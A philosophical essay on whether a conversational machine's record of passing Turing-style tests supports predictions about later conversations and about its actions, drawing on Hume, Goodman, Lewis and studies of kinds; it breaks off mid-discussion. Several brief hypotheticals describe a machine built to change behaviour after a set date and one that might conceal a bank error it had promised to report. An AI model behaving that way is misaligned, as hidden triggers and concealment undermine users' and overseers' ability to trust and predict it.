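# Can we predict what a machine will do from the fact that it has so far talked like a person?

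## A machine that has so far talked like a person

Some computer programs hold typed conversations that people cannot tell from conversations with a person. Suppose one such program has done this many times, and no one has ever identified it as a machine. Do its past conversations justify a prediction about the next one, or about what it will do when someone gives it a task instead of a question? This is a problem in epistemology, the part of philosophy concerned with what we may reasonably believe and on what grounds. It is also a practical problem, since anyone who relies on a program because it has answered well before is making this kind of prediction.

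### Turing's game

The usual starting point is a party game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, then has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version that people now call the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person of either sex and tries to tell which is the machine. The judge may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the respondent declines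 ("I never could write poetry"), and an addition problem, which the respondent answers after about thirty seconds and gets wrong by a hundred.

However long a Turing test runs, however often it is repeated and whatever pass rate it requires, the judges can ask only a finite number of questions. Turing thought that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Those figures were part of his forecast rather than requirements of the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the length of the conversation and the pass rate are adjustable, and Turing never fixed a number of trials.

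The conclusions that people draw from a pass have no such limit. Three centuries earlier, Descartes had denied that any machine could give a meaningful answer to "whatever is said in its presence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, a condition that covers every remark anyone could make. The definition of conversational intelligence that the philosopher Ned Block attacks in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) is just as broad. It requires a system to respond sensibly to verbal stimuli "whatever they may be". Those stimuli include everything the judge might have typed but didn't, and a judge can try very few of them in five minutes.

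### Three predictions

Our example is a program that has held 300 typed five-minute conversations, which we will call the record. Every judge knew that the other party might be a machine, and every judge took it for a person. The set-up follows a simpler form of the test that Turing described on BBC radio in 1952. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) quotes his description, in which a jury judges many times and sometimes faces a real man, so that it cannot answer "machine" every time without thinking. In the three-player game, a perfect imitator would win only about half its rounds, because the judge has to pick one of two players. The example is deliberately generous to the machine. An unbroken run of 300 is probably better than real people would manage, since a judge on the lookout for machines will sometimes mistake a person for one.

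Here are three things one might predict.

- **(A)** The next conversation of the same sort will also pass.
- **(B)** A conversation of ten hours, on subjects that none of the 300 touched, will pass.
- **(C)** Given a task outside conversation, the machine will do what it said it would do.

Prediction A concerns only conversation 301, which differs from the earlier conversations in almost nothing except its date and the particular questions. Some writers would still give the record little weight. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) reads the test as requiring a pen-pal who could keep up the correspondence for a lifetime, and remarks that fooling everybody seventy times is scientifically meaningless. That seems right if the aim is to show that someone has built a lifelong pen-pal, but it is too strong for a prediction about one more conversation.

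B changes both the length of the conversation and its subjects. The record contains 25 hours of talk, but no stretch of it lasted longer than five minutes, and B's conversation lasts ten hours. Over that time, a program might contradict what it said about its childhood three hours earlier, or keep repeating the same few jokes, and no five-minute exchange would reveal this. The unfamiliar subjects are a smaller obstacle than they look, because passing means answering as a person would, and people are ignorant of most things, so the witness who declined to write a sonnet did nothing suspicious. But the machine must be ignorant in the way that people are, and consistently so for all ten hours.

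Prediction C is about what the machine will do outside conversation. Suppose a judge asked the program what it would do if it managed someone's accounts and found a bank error in the owner's favour, and it replied that it would report the error. Now someone gives it the accounts. Turing deliberately excluded such tests from the game. Witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they please, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". He reasonably wanted to avoid penalising a machine for having the wrong sort of body. As a result, the record contains no case in which anyone compared what the machine said it would do with what it did outside the conversation. At most, it contains small promises kept within the conversation, such as returning to a question later. Three thousand more conversations under the same rules would still not provide that comparison.

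Harnad, however, argues that the ability to talk coherently about objects and events surely draws on an ability to identify and deal with them. If so, talking well is indirect evidence of practical competence. But C is about whether the machine will do the task, and this evidence bears only on whether it could.

Block's terms for this difference are "disposition" and "capacity". A disposition is a property that consists in, or explains, how a thing would respond under given conditions, such as sugar's solubility in water. To a first approximation, Block writes it as a list of conditionals of the form "if this input, then that output". A capacity is what a thing can do when its internal condition allows, whether or not it is inclined to, so its conditionals have to mention internal states as well as inputs. Someone paralysed by the poison curare keeps the capacity for conversation but loses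 the disposition. Block also imagines an intelligent machine that has no disposition to act intelligently, because it is programmed to believe that doing so is against its interest. A, B and C all concern what the machine will do, so a capacity is not enough for any of them.

A machine might pass the Turing test by accident, as Block notes, so passing doesn't prove that it is disposed to pass. Shieber gives the example of monkeys at typewriters, which have a tiny chance of typing good answers to every question. More tests make such an accident less likely but never rule it out. This is a defect if passing is meant to be a logically sufficient condition for intelligence, but it matters much less for prediction, which can only give probabilities anyway.

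### Hume's problem

Projection is inferring that what held in observed cases will also hold in unobserved ones, including future ones. A property is projectible when its observed instances give us reason to expect more. Bread's power to nourish is projectible, since the bread people have eaten so far gives us reason to expect that the next loaf will nourish too. But if the first ten passengers to board a bus all have birthdays on even dates, that gives us no reason to expect the same of the eleventh.

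Philosophers call inferences of this form inductive, and the classic doubt about them comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). Hume asked what reasoning takes us from the fact that bread has nourished us so far to the claim that the next loaf will too. The inference seems to need a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Pure reasoning cannot prove this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. For example, something could fall from the clouds and look in every way like snow, but burn like fire. Experience cannot prove the principle either, because every argument from experience to the future assumes it, so the proof would be circular. Even so, Hume thought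 we go on making these inferences out of custom, a habit of mind that argument neither produces nor can remove. Henderson describes many replies, including that reasoning can at least show the conclusion to be probable, and that a belief may be justified without such an argument. She also reports that a significant number of philosophers think the problem is insoluble.

The argument applies to people as much as to machines. Thirty years of a friend's honesty do not entail that he will be honest on Thursday, just as the record does not entail that conversation 301 will pass. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a later chapter of the same book, Hume treats people and objects alike. He no more expects an honest and wealthy friend who visits his house to stab him for his silver inkstand than he expects the house, which is new and solidly built, to fall down. Either could happen, since a sudden frenzy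 might seize the friend or an earthquake might shake the house. The objection to prediction A that the past never guarantees the future is therefore true, but it gives no reason to distrust the machine more than the bread.

### The narrower question

What remains is a comparison. Does this machine give worse grounds for A, B and C than a person with the same record would?

If a stranger had held the same 300 typed conversations with the same result, hardly anyone would hesitate over A, or over B provided the stranger could eat and sleep. Most of us would be only fairly confident about C, because people do not always do what they said they would. The standard for the machine is therefore reasonably low, since it only has to be as predictable as a stranger.

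But our confidence in the stranger can't come mainly from the 300 conversations, because one would have given us nearly as much. Hume wrote that hearing "rational discourse in the dark" assures us that some person is there, because such discourse is an effect of the way human beings are made. Once we infer that there is a person, we can use everything else we know about people, for instance that they remember at supper what they said at breakfast, or that they can usually do the simple things they can describe. That knowledge made the stranger easy to predict. We know that no person is there when the machine talks, so we need some other reason to apply that knowledge to it.

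If a machine has so far talked like a person, we might be able to predict what it will do, because it may belong to some kind along with people. A kind is a class whose members share many properties for a common reason, so we can learn about the rest from a few. But the machine may instead be a mimic, a thing whose outward features were shaped to resemble those of something else, and then the resemblance might end where the shaping ended. The question is open for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to act as conversational assistants.

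Turing saw that a record of a machine's behaviour could be useless for some predictions. He had set up a small program on the computer at Manchester that took in one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. An observer could still predict that the reply would be a sixteen-figure number and would arrive within two seconds. Predictions A and B are coarse in the same way, since they forecast only that the machine will type the sort of thing a person might type. C is more specific because it picks out one course of action among many. This is a second reason, besides the missing instances, to expect C to be the hardest of the three to support.

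Coarse predictions can fail as well. A program that behaves one way before a set date and another way after it could have produced the same 300 conversations. Turing also warned against generalising from a narrow sample, though he was criticising people who had seen thousands of limited machines and concluded that machines must be limited. He compared them to English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The warning applies equally to someone who has seen 300 short chats and feels sure how the machine will behave in a ten-hour one.

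In one respect, the machine could be easier to predict than the stranger. Turing pointed out that one can calculate what a digital computer will do from the full table of its states and rules, and nobody has such a table for a human being. He did not expect this to help much with machines that learn, because he thought their teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside them, though the teacher might still be able to predict their behavior to some extent.

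### Whether the machine thinks

We can predict what the machine will do without settling whether it thinks, a question that Turing called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Two people who disagree about that question can make the same prediction about conversation 301. Harnad distinguishes the risk that Hume described, which comes with every generalisation from experience, from the risk that comes from the problem of other minds, which is that the only way to be certain that a thing has a mind is to be that thing. A prediction carries only the first risk, because conversation 301 will take place and the judge's verdict will show whether the prediction was right. No number of further conversations would show for certain that the machine feels anything.

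Whether a machine thinks may affect what we should expect it to do, depending on what thinking is. Shieber contrasts two pictures of intelligence. In the first, it is like fluency in Italian, because nobody could show all the symptoms for an hour and be faking. In the second, it is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy can cough convincingly and be well. If thinking is like fluency, saying that the machine thinks gives us no grounds for prediction beyond a description of how it talks. If it is like a cold, finding the cause would support predictions well beyond the conversations we have seen, much as a doctor who has found an infection can say something about tomorrow's symptoms.

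Even then, we predict from the cause, which we can often describe without using the word "think". An imagined device called the look-up machine, for example, stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a fixed length. Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956. A look-up machine built for five-minute conversations would have produced the whole record, and it would go on to satisfy A but fail B at the start of the sixth minute. Most people would deny that such a device thinks, but the reason to expect it to fail B is that it has no replies stored past five minutes.

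## Does describing a thing already predict what it will do?

Some philosophers think that attributing any property to a thing already says something about how it would behave. On their view, a person who describes the machine has made predictions about it, whether or not they meant to, so nobody can accept the whole record and still decline to predict anything about conversation 301. If they are right, we need no further argument to get from describing the machine to predicting what it will do.

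### Brittle, hard and red

The view is easiest to accept for words like "brittle" and "soluble". In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) points out that glass can be brittle without ever breaking, because calling it brittle means that it would shatter if someone struck or strained it. Many words for people work the same way. A man can be a habitual smoker without smoking now, as long as he tends to smoke when he is not "eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending funerals". Ryle compares such statements to tickets that entitle the holder to travel from one fact to another. If we know that John Doe can read French and hear that he has read a telegram in French, we may infer that he understood it.

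Ryle contrasted these words with words for particular episodes, such as "is smoking now". Nelson Goodman, in the second chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), argued that dispositional words are much more common than we suppose, because they do not all end in "-ible" or "-able". To call a thing flexible is to say that it can bend under pressure. Likewise, to call a thing hard is to say that it can resist scratching by most other things, and to call it red is to say that it can look a certain way in certain lights. "Hard" and "red" are therefore as dispositional as "flexible", even though they seem to describe only how a thing is now.

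The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Karl Popper among the philosophers who hold that all properties, with suitable qualifications, are essentially dispositional. Popper argued that no observation can verify the sentence "Here is a glass of water", because "glass" and "water" are words for bodies that behave in law-like ways, and this behavior covers far more than anyone can observe. If we tipped out the contents and they did not wet the table, we would probably conclude that the glass had never held water, even though the contents had looked exactly like it.

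Popper's argument also applies to the record of past conversations. When we say that the machine has held 300 conversations, we assume that it produced the replies itself. Block describes a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies as long as an intelligent person is at the other end, but has no capacity to produce them itself. If an engineer found a radio receiver inside our machine, we would have to withdraw the claim that it had ever held a conversation. The record is therefore a hypothesis about where 300 sets of replies came from, and that hypothesis would still be true if the machine were destroyed before conversation 301.

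### Built in Leeds

Some properties, such as having been built in Leeds, seem to predict nothing about what a machine will do. A defender of the general view could adapt an argument from the philosopher D. H. Mellor. He argued that even being triangular, which seems to be just a fact about a thing's present shape, implies a conditional: if someone counted the thing's corners correctly, the result would be three. Similarly, if someone correctly traced the machine's origin, they would find that it was built in Leeds.

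Whether Mellor's conditional follows depends mainly on what "correctly" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Prior's reply that it does not follow if counting correctly means using the right method, because in a world with strange enough laws of nature the right method would always give the wrong number. If counting correctly means getting the right answer, the conditional is true but trivial. In the Leeds case, the conditional is about what an investigator would find out, not how the machine will behave.

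Knowing that the machine comes from Leeds can still help us predict, for instance, that it has a British plug, but only because we know other things about what factories in Leeds produce. "Has passed 300 conversations" is also a historical property. Once true, it stays true even if the machine breaks down the next morning, so we cannot use it alone to predict whether the machine will break down. Momentary properties, such as typing a comma, are over before we can use them to predict anything.

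Goodman argued that almost all words for lasting characteristics also predict what a thing will do, but he excepted words for events, such as "bends" and "breaks". The record of how a machine has talked so far is a list of events, so his argument does not make it a prediction.

Another objection is that even "brittle" describes a state of the glass, distinct from the behaviour it underlies. Ryle held the opposite view, writing that to have a dispositional property "is not to be in a particular state". David Lewis (1997) explains in *Finkish Dispositions* that we can assume a disposition has a causal basis. In fragile glass, this is the property that joins with the blow to cause the breaking. David Armstrong identified the disposition with this basis. Prior and her colleagues identified it with the more abstract property of having some suitable basis or other, which all fragile things can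 share even if they break for different reasons. Lewis would have sided with Prior if forced to choose.

If Armstrong is right, we can describe what a thing's brittleness is without mentioning breaking, but we need the laws of nature to work out whether it will break. An engineer's list of every switch in our machine would be such a description. We might learn a great deal about conversation 301 from it, but only if we knew how such switches work. Prior's view draws attention to a different risk. Two machines could share the disposition to talk like a person but have different bases for it, and one might then lose the disposition in circumstances where the other would keep it.

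### Three meanings of "projects"

Someone who claims that a property projects behaviour could mean that having the property entails a conditional, such as "if anyone strikes it, it will break". They could mean only that having the property makes the behaviour more likely. Or they could mean that, whenever we use the property to predict, we presuppose that it will persist.

These are different claims. A glass that came free with a tank of petrol may be more likely to break than most glasses, but its origin doesn't entail that it will. A glass that is brittle today will break when someone drops it next Thursday only if it is still brittle then.

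The claim about entailment is the boldest, and it faces a counterexample even for fragility, which ought to be the easiest case. The simplest account, which Ryle and Goodman both endorsed, is that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird gave the counterexample of a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass is still fragile, but it would not break if the box were struck. Johnston says that the packing masks the disposition, because it blocks the process by which a blow would break the glass but leaves the glass itself unchanged.

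In other cases, the disposition itself disappears at the moment of testing. C. B. Martin imagined a device that makes a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it, and Lewis observes that a fast circuit-breaker does nearly the same thing. Lewis's own example is a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass and plans to cast a spell the instant anyone strikes it, so that it stops being fragile before it can break. Until then he does nothing to the glass, so it is exactly like the others from its production line and just as fragile. Lewis calls such a disposition finkish, because it "would straight away vanish if put to the test".

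An object can also give the response without having the disposition. In another of Lewis's stories, a man who hates styrofoam recognises the sound of someone striking a styrofoam dish, and comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if anyone struck it, but most of us would hesitate to call it fragile.

All of these things could happen to a conversational machine. A filter on the line might delete its replies on certain subjects. An engineer might have arranged for a much cruder program to take over once a conversation reached an hour. Or a technician might sit beside the machine and restart it whenever it began to ramble. The machine would then resemble Lewis's Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis says that the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Similarly, the machine's success would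 depend on the technician's disposition, and prediction A would be safe only while the technician was on duty.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple account. They argue that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but only to break when struck without the packing. Theirs is now a minority position. According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, it is widely held that analysing dispositions as conditionals is a mistake, largely because of masked and finkish cases. Lewis suspected that part of the argument about masking was only a difference between "styles of book-keeping". That seems right where prediction is concerned, because on either view we have to find out about the packing. If a glass can keep its disposition to break while something prevents the breaking, we can know about the disposition without knowing whether the glass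 will break. If it loses the disposition whenever something would prevent the breaking, we cannot know that it has the disposition until we have checked for packing and sorcerers.

The claim about probability is easier to defend. Lewis accepts as a rough generalisation that fragile things mostly break when struck. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman build this into their definition, on which a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of possible cases. A glass protected by packing then counts as fragile, because it would break in plenty of other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to say what a proportion of infinitely many cases means. Predicting a particular case is also difficult, because the next one may be unusual. For example, a machine that would pass in nine conversations out of ten might fail in every conversation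 that lasts more than an hour.

The claim about persistence is true, but it makes prediction harder. Lewis defines what a thing is disposed to do at a given time, and points out that dispositions come and go, as when a glass-blower anneals a new joint to make it less fragile. A thing can also stop being hard or red. Choi even imagines a triangle that would turn into a rectangle as soon as someone began to count its corners. So even if Goodman is right about "hard" and "red", calling a thing hard or red describes at most what it is disposed to do now. To predict what it will do on Thursday, we must also assume that it won't have changed by then, and Hume asked us to justify that kind of assumption.

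Calling the liquid in Popper's glass "water" still leaves us in doubt about what it will do, though the example may look like an exception. If the liquid stopped behaving like water tomorrow, we might deny that it had ever been water. Using the word this way makes us certain that water will go on behaving like water, but correspondingly less certain that the glass contains any.

### What a thing can do

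Many descriptions are about what a thing can do, and these are even weaker as predictions because they attribute capacities rather than dispositions. Block writes a disposition as "if input *i*, then output *o*" and a capacity as "if internal state *s* and input *i*, then output *o*".

In a human being, *s* includes at least the relevant beliefs and desires, and working organs for taking in questions and giving answers. In a machine, it might include only intact fuses. An intelligent person who perfectly feigns stupidity still has the capacity to answer sensibly, because he would do so if he wanted to.

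If we know only that a machine can converse like a person and that a judge is about to ask it a question, we can't infer anything about its reply. We also need to know whether the machine is in state *s*. If *s* depends only on the machine's fuses, we can open the case and look, but if *s* includes wanting to answer, we may have no way to check except by asking the question.

Block admits that his account is sketchy and that someone needs to specify which internal states may count as *s*. If any state counts, a computer with an empty disk has the capacity to converse like a person, since it would do so if it contained the right program. A statement about capacity is useful only if we know that the thing is often in the required state or could easily get into it. Such a statement is also hard to disprove. If the machine passes 300 times and then fails, its owner can always reply that it could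 have passed but its internal state was unusual.

### Four descriptions of the machine

We can compare four claims that people might make about the machine. The most modest is that it *has matched a person*. This describes only the record so far and entails nothing about conversation 301. It may well make a pass more probable, but only when combined with other things we believe, in the same way that the machine's coming from Leeds makes it more likely to have a British plug.

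Saying that a machine *matches a person* attributes a disposition to it, and this does support predictions. Which predictions it supports depends on what we mean, because the phrase doesn't specify how long the conversation may last or how expert the judge may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about "poisonous", which usually means poisonous to humans but can mean something else when the talk is about dogs. If we mean that the machine matches a person in five-minute typed conversations, prediction A is reasonable, provided that nothing interferes and the machine stays as it is. Prediction B is not reasonable, since even a look-up machine with five minutes' worth of stored replies would fit the description. If we mean conversations of any length, B is reasonable as well, but the record gives much less support to the claim that the machine matches a person in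 this sense.

If we used "matches a person" the way Popper uses "water" in his argument, a failure in conversation 301 would show that the machine had never matched a person. A machine that did match a person would then be certain to succeed in the next conversation, but we could no longer tell from 300 conversations that the machine matched a person.

Saying that the machine *can converse like a person* attributes a capacity to it. Unless it passed by accident, the record is good evidence that it had this capacity and that its internal state was suitable on 300 occasions. Prediction A requires the state to be suitable once more. That prediction might be quite safe for a machine with intact fuses and no preferences, but riskier for one that answers only if it wants to. The capacity to converse gives little support to prediction C on its own, because managing someone's accounts is a different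 activity.

The most ambitious description is that the machine *thinks*. Ryle observes that brittleness shows itself in nearly the same way every time, whereas other dispositions can take a "wide and perhaps unlimited variety of shapes". Thinking is presumably one of these other dispositions, so it should affect what the machine does with the accounts as well as what it types. But knowing that the machine thinks does little to help us predict any one action. Block recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if he knows what it is. He will not take it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if he cares more about avoiding an obligation to return the favour. Similarly, a thinking machine that wanted to report the bank error would do so only if it noticed the error and had no stronger reason to keep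 quiet. It might also decide to stop after 300 conversations. Knowing that the machine matches a person in short conversations would help more with prediction A than knowing that it thinks.

Of these four descriptions, only "has matched a person" comes directly from the record, and it is also the only one that does not by itself predict anything. We therefore need to justify the inference from it to one of the others. Ryle describes a boy who has never heard of the rules of chess but happens to move his knight in a way that they permit. A spectator could not tell from that move whether the boy knew the rule. If he went on to make 300 legal moves, and protested whenever his opponent made an illegal one, we would have no doubt that he knew it. The number of moves makes luck very unlikely, but we also rely on what we know about boys and how they learn games.

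The machine's 300 conversations rule out luck about as well. But we can't use them to determine whether the machine will keep matching a person after the end of December. Goodman illustrated this difficulty with the made-up colour word "grue". To expect the machine to pass in January, we need a reason to think that matching a person is a projectible property in a machine.

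## How membership of a kind supports prediction

A chemist who finds that one pure sample of copper melts at about 1,085 °C can expect every other pure sample to do the same. Europeans saw only white swans for centuries and expected all swans to be white, until a Dutch expedition found black ones in Western Australia in 1697. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to establish a general conclusion, while in other cases thousands of instances without a known exception do very little to establish one. He thought anyone who could answer this would have solved the problem of induction. The machine's 300 conversations might be like the copper sample or like the swans, and we can't tell which from their number.

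### Copper, swans and third sons

The chemist can rely on one sample because she already knows a good deal about elements. All copper atoms have the same number of protons and so the same arrangement of electrons, which determines how strongly they hold together and the temperature at which the metal melts. She also knows that other pure metals have fixed melting points, so one careful measurement is enough to find copper's. Measuring one candle would not tell her the melting point of all candles, because candle-makers use several waxes that melt at different temperatures.

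The people who concluded that all swans are white had seen far more instances, but colour often differs between closely related birds. Mill noted that animals vary more in colour than in anatomy. Someone who cut open a single white swan and found a four-chambered heart could safely have concluded that all swans had one, including the black swans that no European had seen.

Goodman pointed out that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have a reason to think that other pieces do too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the others are. If the first twenty men we asked were all third sons, we would probably begin to expect the twenty-first to be one too, but only because we would suspect that something had brought them together, such as a dinner for third sons.

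A property can therefore be projectible across one class of things and not another. Philosophy Etc's *Natural and Projectible Predicates* (2008) discusses the property of being owned by a reader called Rachael. If she owns a few things of some sort, we usually have no reason to think that she owns the rest. Rachael replied by asking about sweaters with "Rachael" written on the tag. Similarly, it could be reasonable to project talking like a person from some of a machine's conversations to its others, but not from some machines to other machines.

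Jade shows how a shared name can mislead us. In 1863, the chemist Alexis Damour established that jewellers were using the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in composition and density. If every piece of jade anyone had ever weighed was jadeite, we would have a long record of pieces with the same density, but it would not predict the density of a piece of nephrite. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade to raise a doubt about psychology. If pain has one physical basis in human beings and a different one in Martians, what we learn from human pain may not apply to theirs. "Things that talk like people" could be a class like jade, with human beings and our machine as two different kinds within it.

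Emeralds are a poor example of a safe induction, though they are the usual one. *Again With the Grue!* (Roberts 2014) uses the example but acknowledges that an emerald is green beryl by definition, so we can know that all emeralds are green without examining any. A jeweller who concluded from emeralds that all beryl is green would be wrong, because aquamarine is blue beryl.

### Grue

In Goodman's puzzle, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before the end of this December and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so we have as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". But the two generalisations disagree about an emerald that a miner digs up in January. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for this to happen, since those examined in December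 stay both green and grue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* explains why Goodman did not dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. His argument uses a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Some good hypotheses also mention times, such as those cosmologists have about what happened within 30 milliseconds of the big bang. The encyclopedia also compares the puzzle to drawing a curve through points on a graph. However many points we have plotted, many different curves fit them all and lead to different predictions about the next point.

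The same puzzle arises for the machine. We can call a conversation *persome* if it takes place before the end of December and the machine talks like a person, or if it takes place later and the machine types nonsense. All 300 conversations are persome. A programmer could easily build a machine whose conversations stay persome in January by making it check the date. Most of us would still expect our machine to go on talking like a person, and we need to explain why.

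Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue". People have used "green", and other words for the same things, in many successful predictions, whereas hardly anyone has used "grue" that way. When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, we should project the one with the better entrenched word. By this rule, we should expect a machine that has talked like a person to keep doing so, because people have relied on one another to talk like people for as long as there have been conversations, and "persome" was coined in this section.

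The objection is that entrenchment is only a record of which words we have used and doesn't explain why we should trust them. If our ancestors had happened to talk about grue things, Goodman's rule would have led them to expect blue emeralds in January. The rule also helps only when we are choosing between two descriptions of the same evidence. "Talks like a person in short conversations" and "talks like a person in conversations of any length" both use familiar words, so entrenchment gives us little help in choosing between them, and prediction B depends on that choice.

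W. V. Quine proposed in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that projectible words are the ones that pick out kinds, and that things belong to a kind because they are similar. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one resembles a blue one. Quine thought that we are born with a sense of similarity, and that it is presumably a product of natural selection, since it gives us "reasonable success in our primitive inductions and expectations" (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). As we grow up, and especially once we learn some science, we replace it with better standards, which is how people came to class whales with mice.

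On Quine's account, ravens are a kind, but the things that are not ravens are too varied to be one, since they include both teapots and days of the week. Similarly, people may be a kind, but things that are not people are not. Learning that the machine is not a person therefore removes one reason to expect it to behave like one, but doesn't give us a reason to expect any other particular behavior.

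One difficulty with Quine's answer is that it relies on the theory of evolution, which scientists support by induction. Quine was untroubled by this circularity because he thought philosophers had no firmer foundation than science. Howard Sankey, in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, also appeals to natural kinds to solve Hume's problem, which he describes as one of circularity. Anyone who does this has to explain how we know that natural kinds exist without generalising from experience. A more practical difficulty is that our ancestors never met anything that talked and was not a person. Natural selection may have made us good at recognising ripe fruit and angry neighbours, but it has not trained our sense that the machine is similar to us.

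On Richard Boyd's account, which puts less weight on how similar things seem to us, many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of a common mechanism. Cats have fur, whiskers and retractable claws because they inherit similar genes and develop in similar ways. No single property is essential, so a hairless cat is still a cat. *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd 1991) holds that we should also treat many social kinds like natural kinds, provided that they matter to explanation or induction. This allows for kinds that people have created, including kinds of machine.

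On Boyd's account, we can project a property only as far as the mechanism that sustains it extends. But someone has to decide what counts as one mechanism, and Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that the answer depends partly on our purposes and on how much detail we care about. If we describe memory and speech very abstractly, human beings and our machine might share a mechanism, but a neurologist and an engineer who described the parts would find two. This objection is serious for anyone who wants nature alone to settle what kinds there are. It seems to me less damaging for prediction, because we can choose a level of detail and then see how well predictions at that level turn out.

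The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes disputes about even the standard examples, including where one species ends and the next begins, since species evolve, and whether microscopic structure alone can define chemical kinds. Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes scientists as revising their categories until the members share important properties that scientists can expect new members to have. We can therefore make reasonable predictions from a kind whose boundaries are still being revised, as people did with copper long before anyone knew about protons.

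### Samples and kinds

Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Induction, Samples, and Kinds* (2011) that there are two ways of generalising from cases, and that they work under different conditions.

We can estimate how many voters in a town support a new bridge by asking a random sample of them. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many we ask and how we choose them. The voters don't need to have anything deep in common. The same method would work even on the men in Goodman's room. If there are a thousand of them and we question two hundred chosen at random, we can estimate fairly well how many of the thousand are third sons.

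The chemist doesn't choose her copper sample at random from all copper, and a second sample mainly protects her against a mistake with the first. Her inference depends on copper being a real kind, and on melting point being the sort of property that members of such a kind share. If she is wrong about either assumption, testing a thousand more pieces may not help, as with the jade samples that all came from one mineral.

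Philosophers disagree about how strictly the first method requires random selection. Roberts hopes to use this method to solve Goodman's puzzle without calling some words projectible and others not. He follows the philosopher Henry Kyburg in holding that a case is random enough if we know nothing that makes it more or less likely than the others to have the property. For example, when a cat walks up to him in the street, he scratches it behind the ears because most cats like that, though for all he knows the people in that neighbourhood adopt disturbed cats that hate being touched. That seems reasonable for one cat, but it would be less reasonable to treat our 300 conversations as a random sample of all possible conversations, because we know they are unusual in that every one lasted five minutes.

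The record might support a prediction in either of Godfrey-Smith's ways. If we treat it as a sample, 300 conversations are much better than three, but they sample only the sort of conversation that the judges held. We could instead use the record to work out what kind of thing the machine is, and a few conversations might then do nearly as well as 300. This second method could support predictions about situations very different from five-minute chats, provided we identify the kind correctly.

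### The shark and the dolphin

People begin to rely on kinds very young, even when appearances suggest a different answer. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed four-year-olds twenty sets of three pictures. In one set, the experimenter told the child that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that a dolphin pops above the water to breathe, pointing to each picture in turn. Then she showed the child a shark, which looked much more like the dolphin, called it a fish, and asked how it breathes.

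The nineteen children who did this task chose the category answer 68 per cent of the time. A second group saw the same pictures but heard the shark called a dolphin, so that its name matched its appearance, and they chose the category answer 88 per cent of the time. A third group saw only the shark, heard that it was a fish, and had to say how it breathes. They gave the category answer 53 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce, so the main group had not known the answers beforehand. More than a third of the main group chose by category on at least fifteen of the twenty sets, and no child chose by appearance that consistently. Twenty undergraduates, who saw the same pictures with harder facts, such as ones about hearts, chose by category 86 per cent of the time.

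The children might have just matched the words, since the experimenter called both animals "fish". Gelman and Markman therefore ran a version in which the two members of a category had different names, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". The figure fell only to 63 per cent, still better than chance. When the children chose which colour of dot to put on a picture, where the category is irrelevant, they chose by category 57 per cent of the time, which did not differ reliably from guessing. The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues have since argued that, for a young child, a shared name just makes two things seem more alike. The result with synonyms is evidence against the simplest form of that explanation, but the gap between 63 and 57 per cent is too small to make that evidence strong.

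When the experimenter instead told other children what the fish and the dolphin weighed, and asked what the shark weighed, only 49 per cent of answers followed the category. Some children evidently saw that a shark's weight has more to do with its size than with its being a fish, although four of the twenty consistently chose by category.

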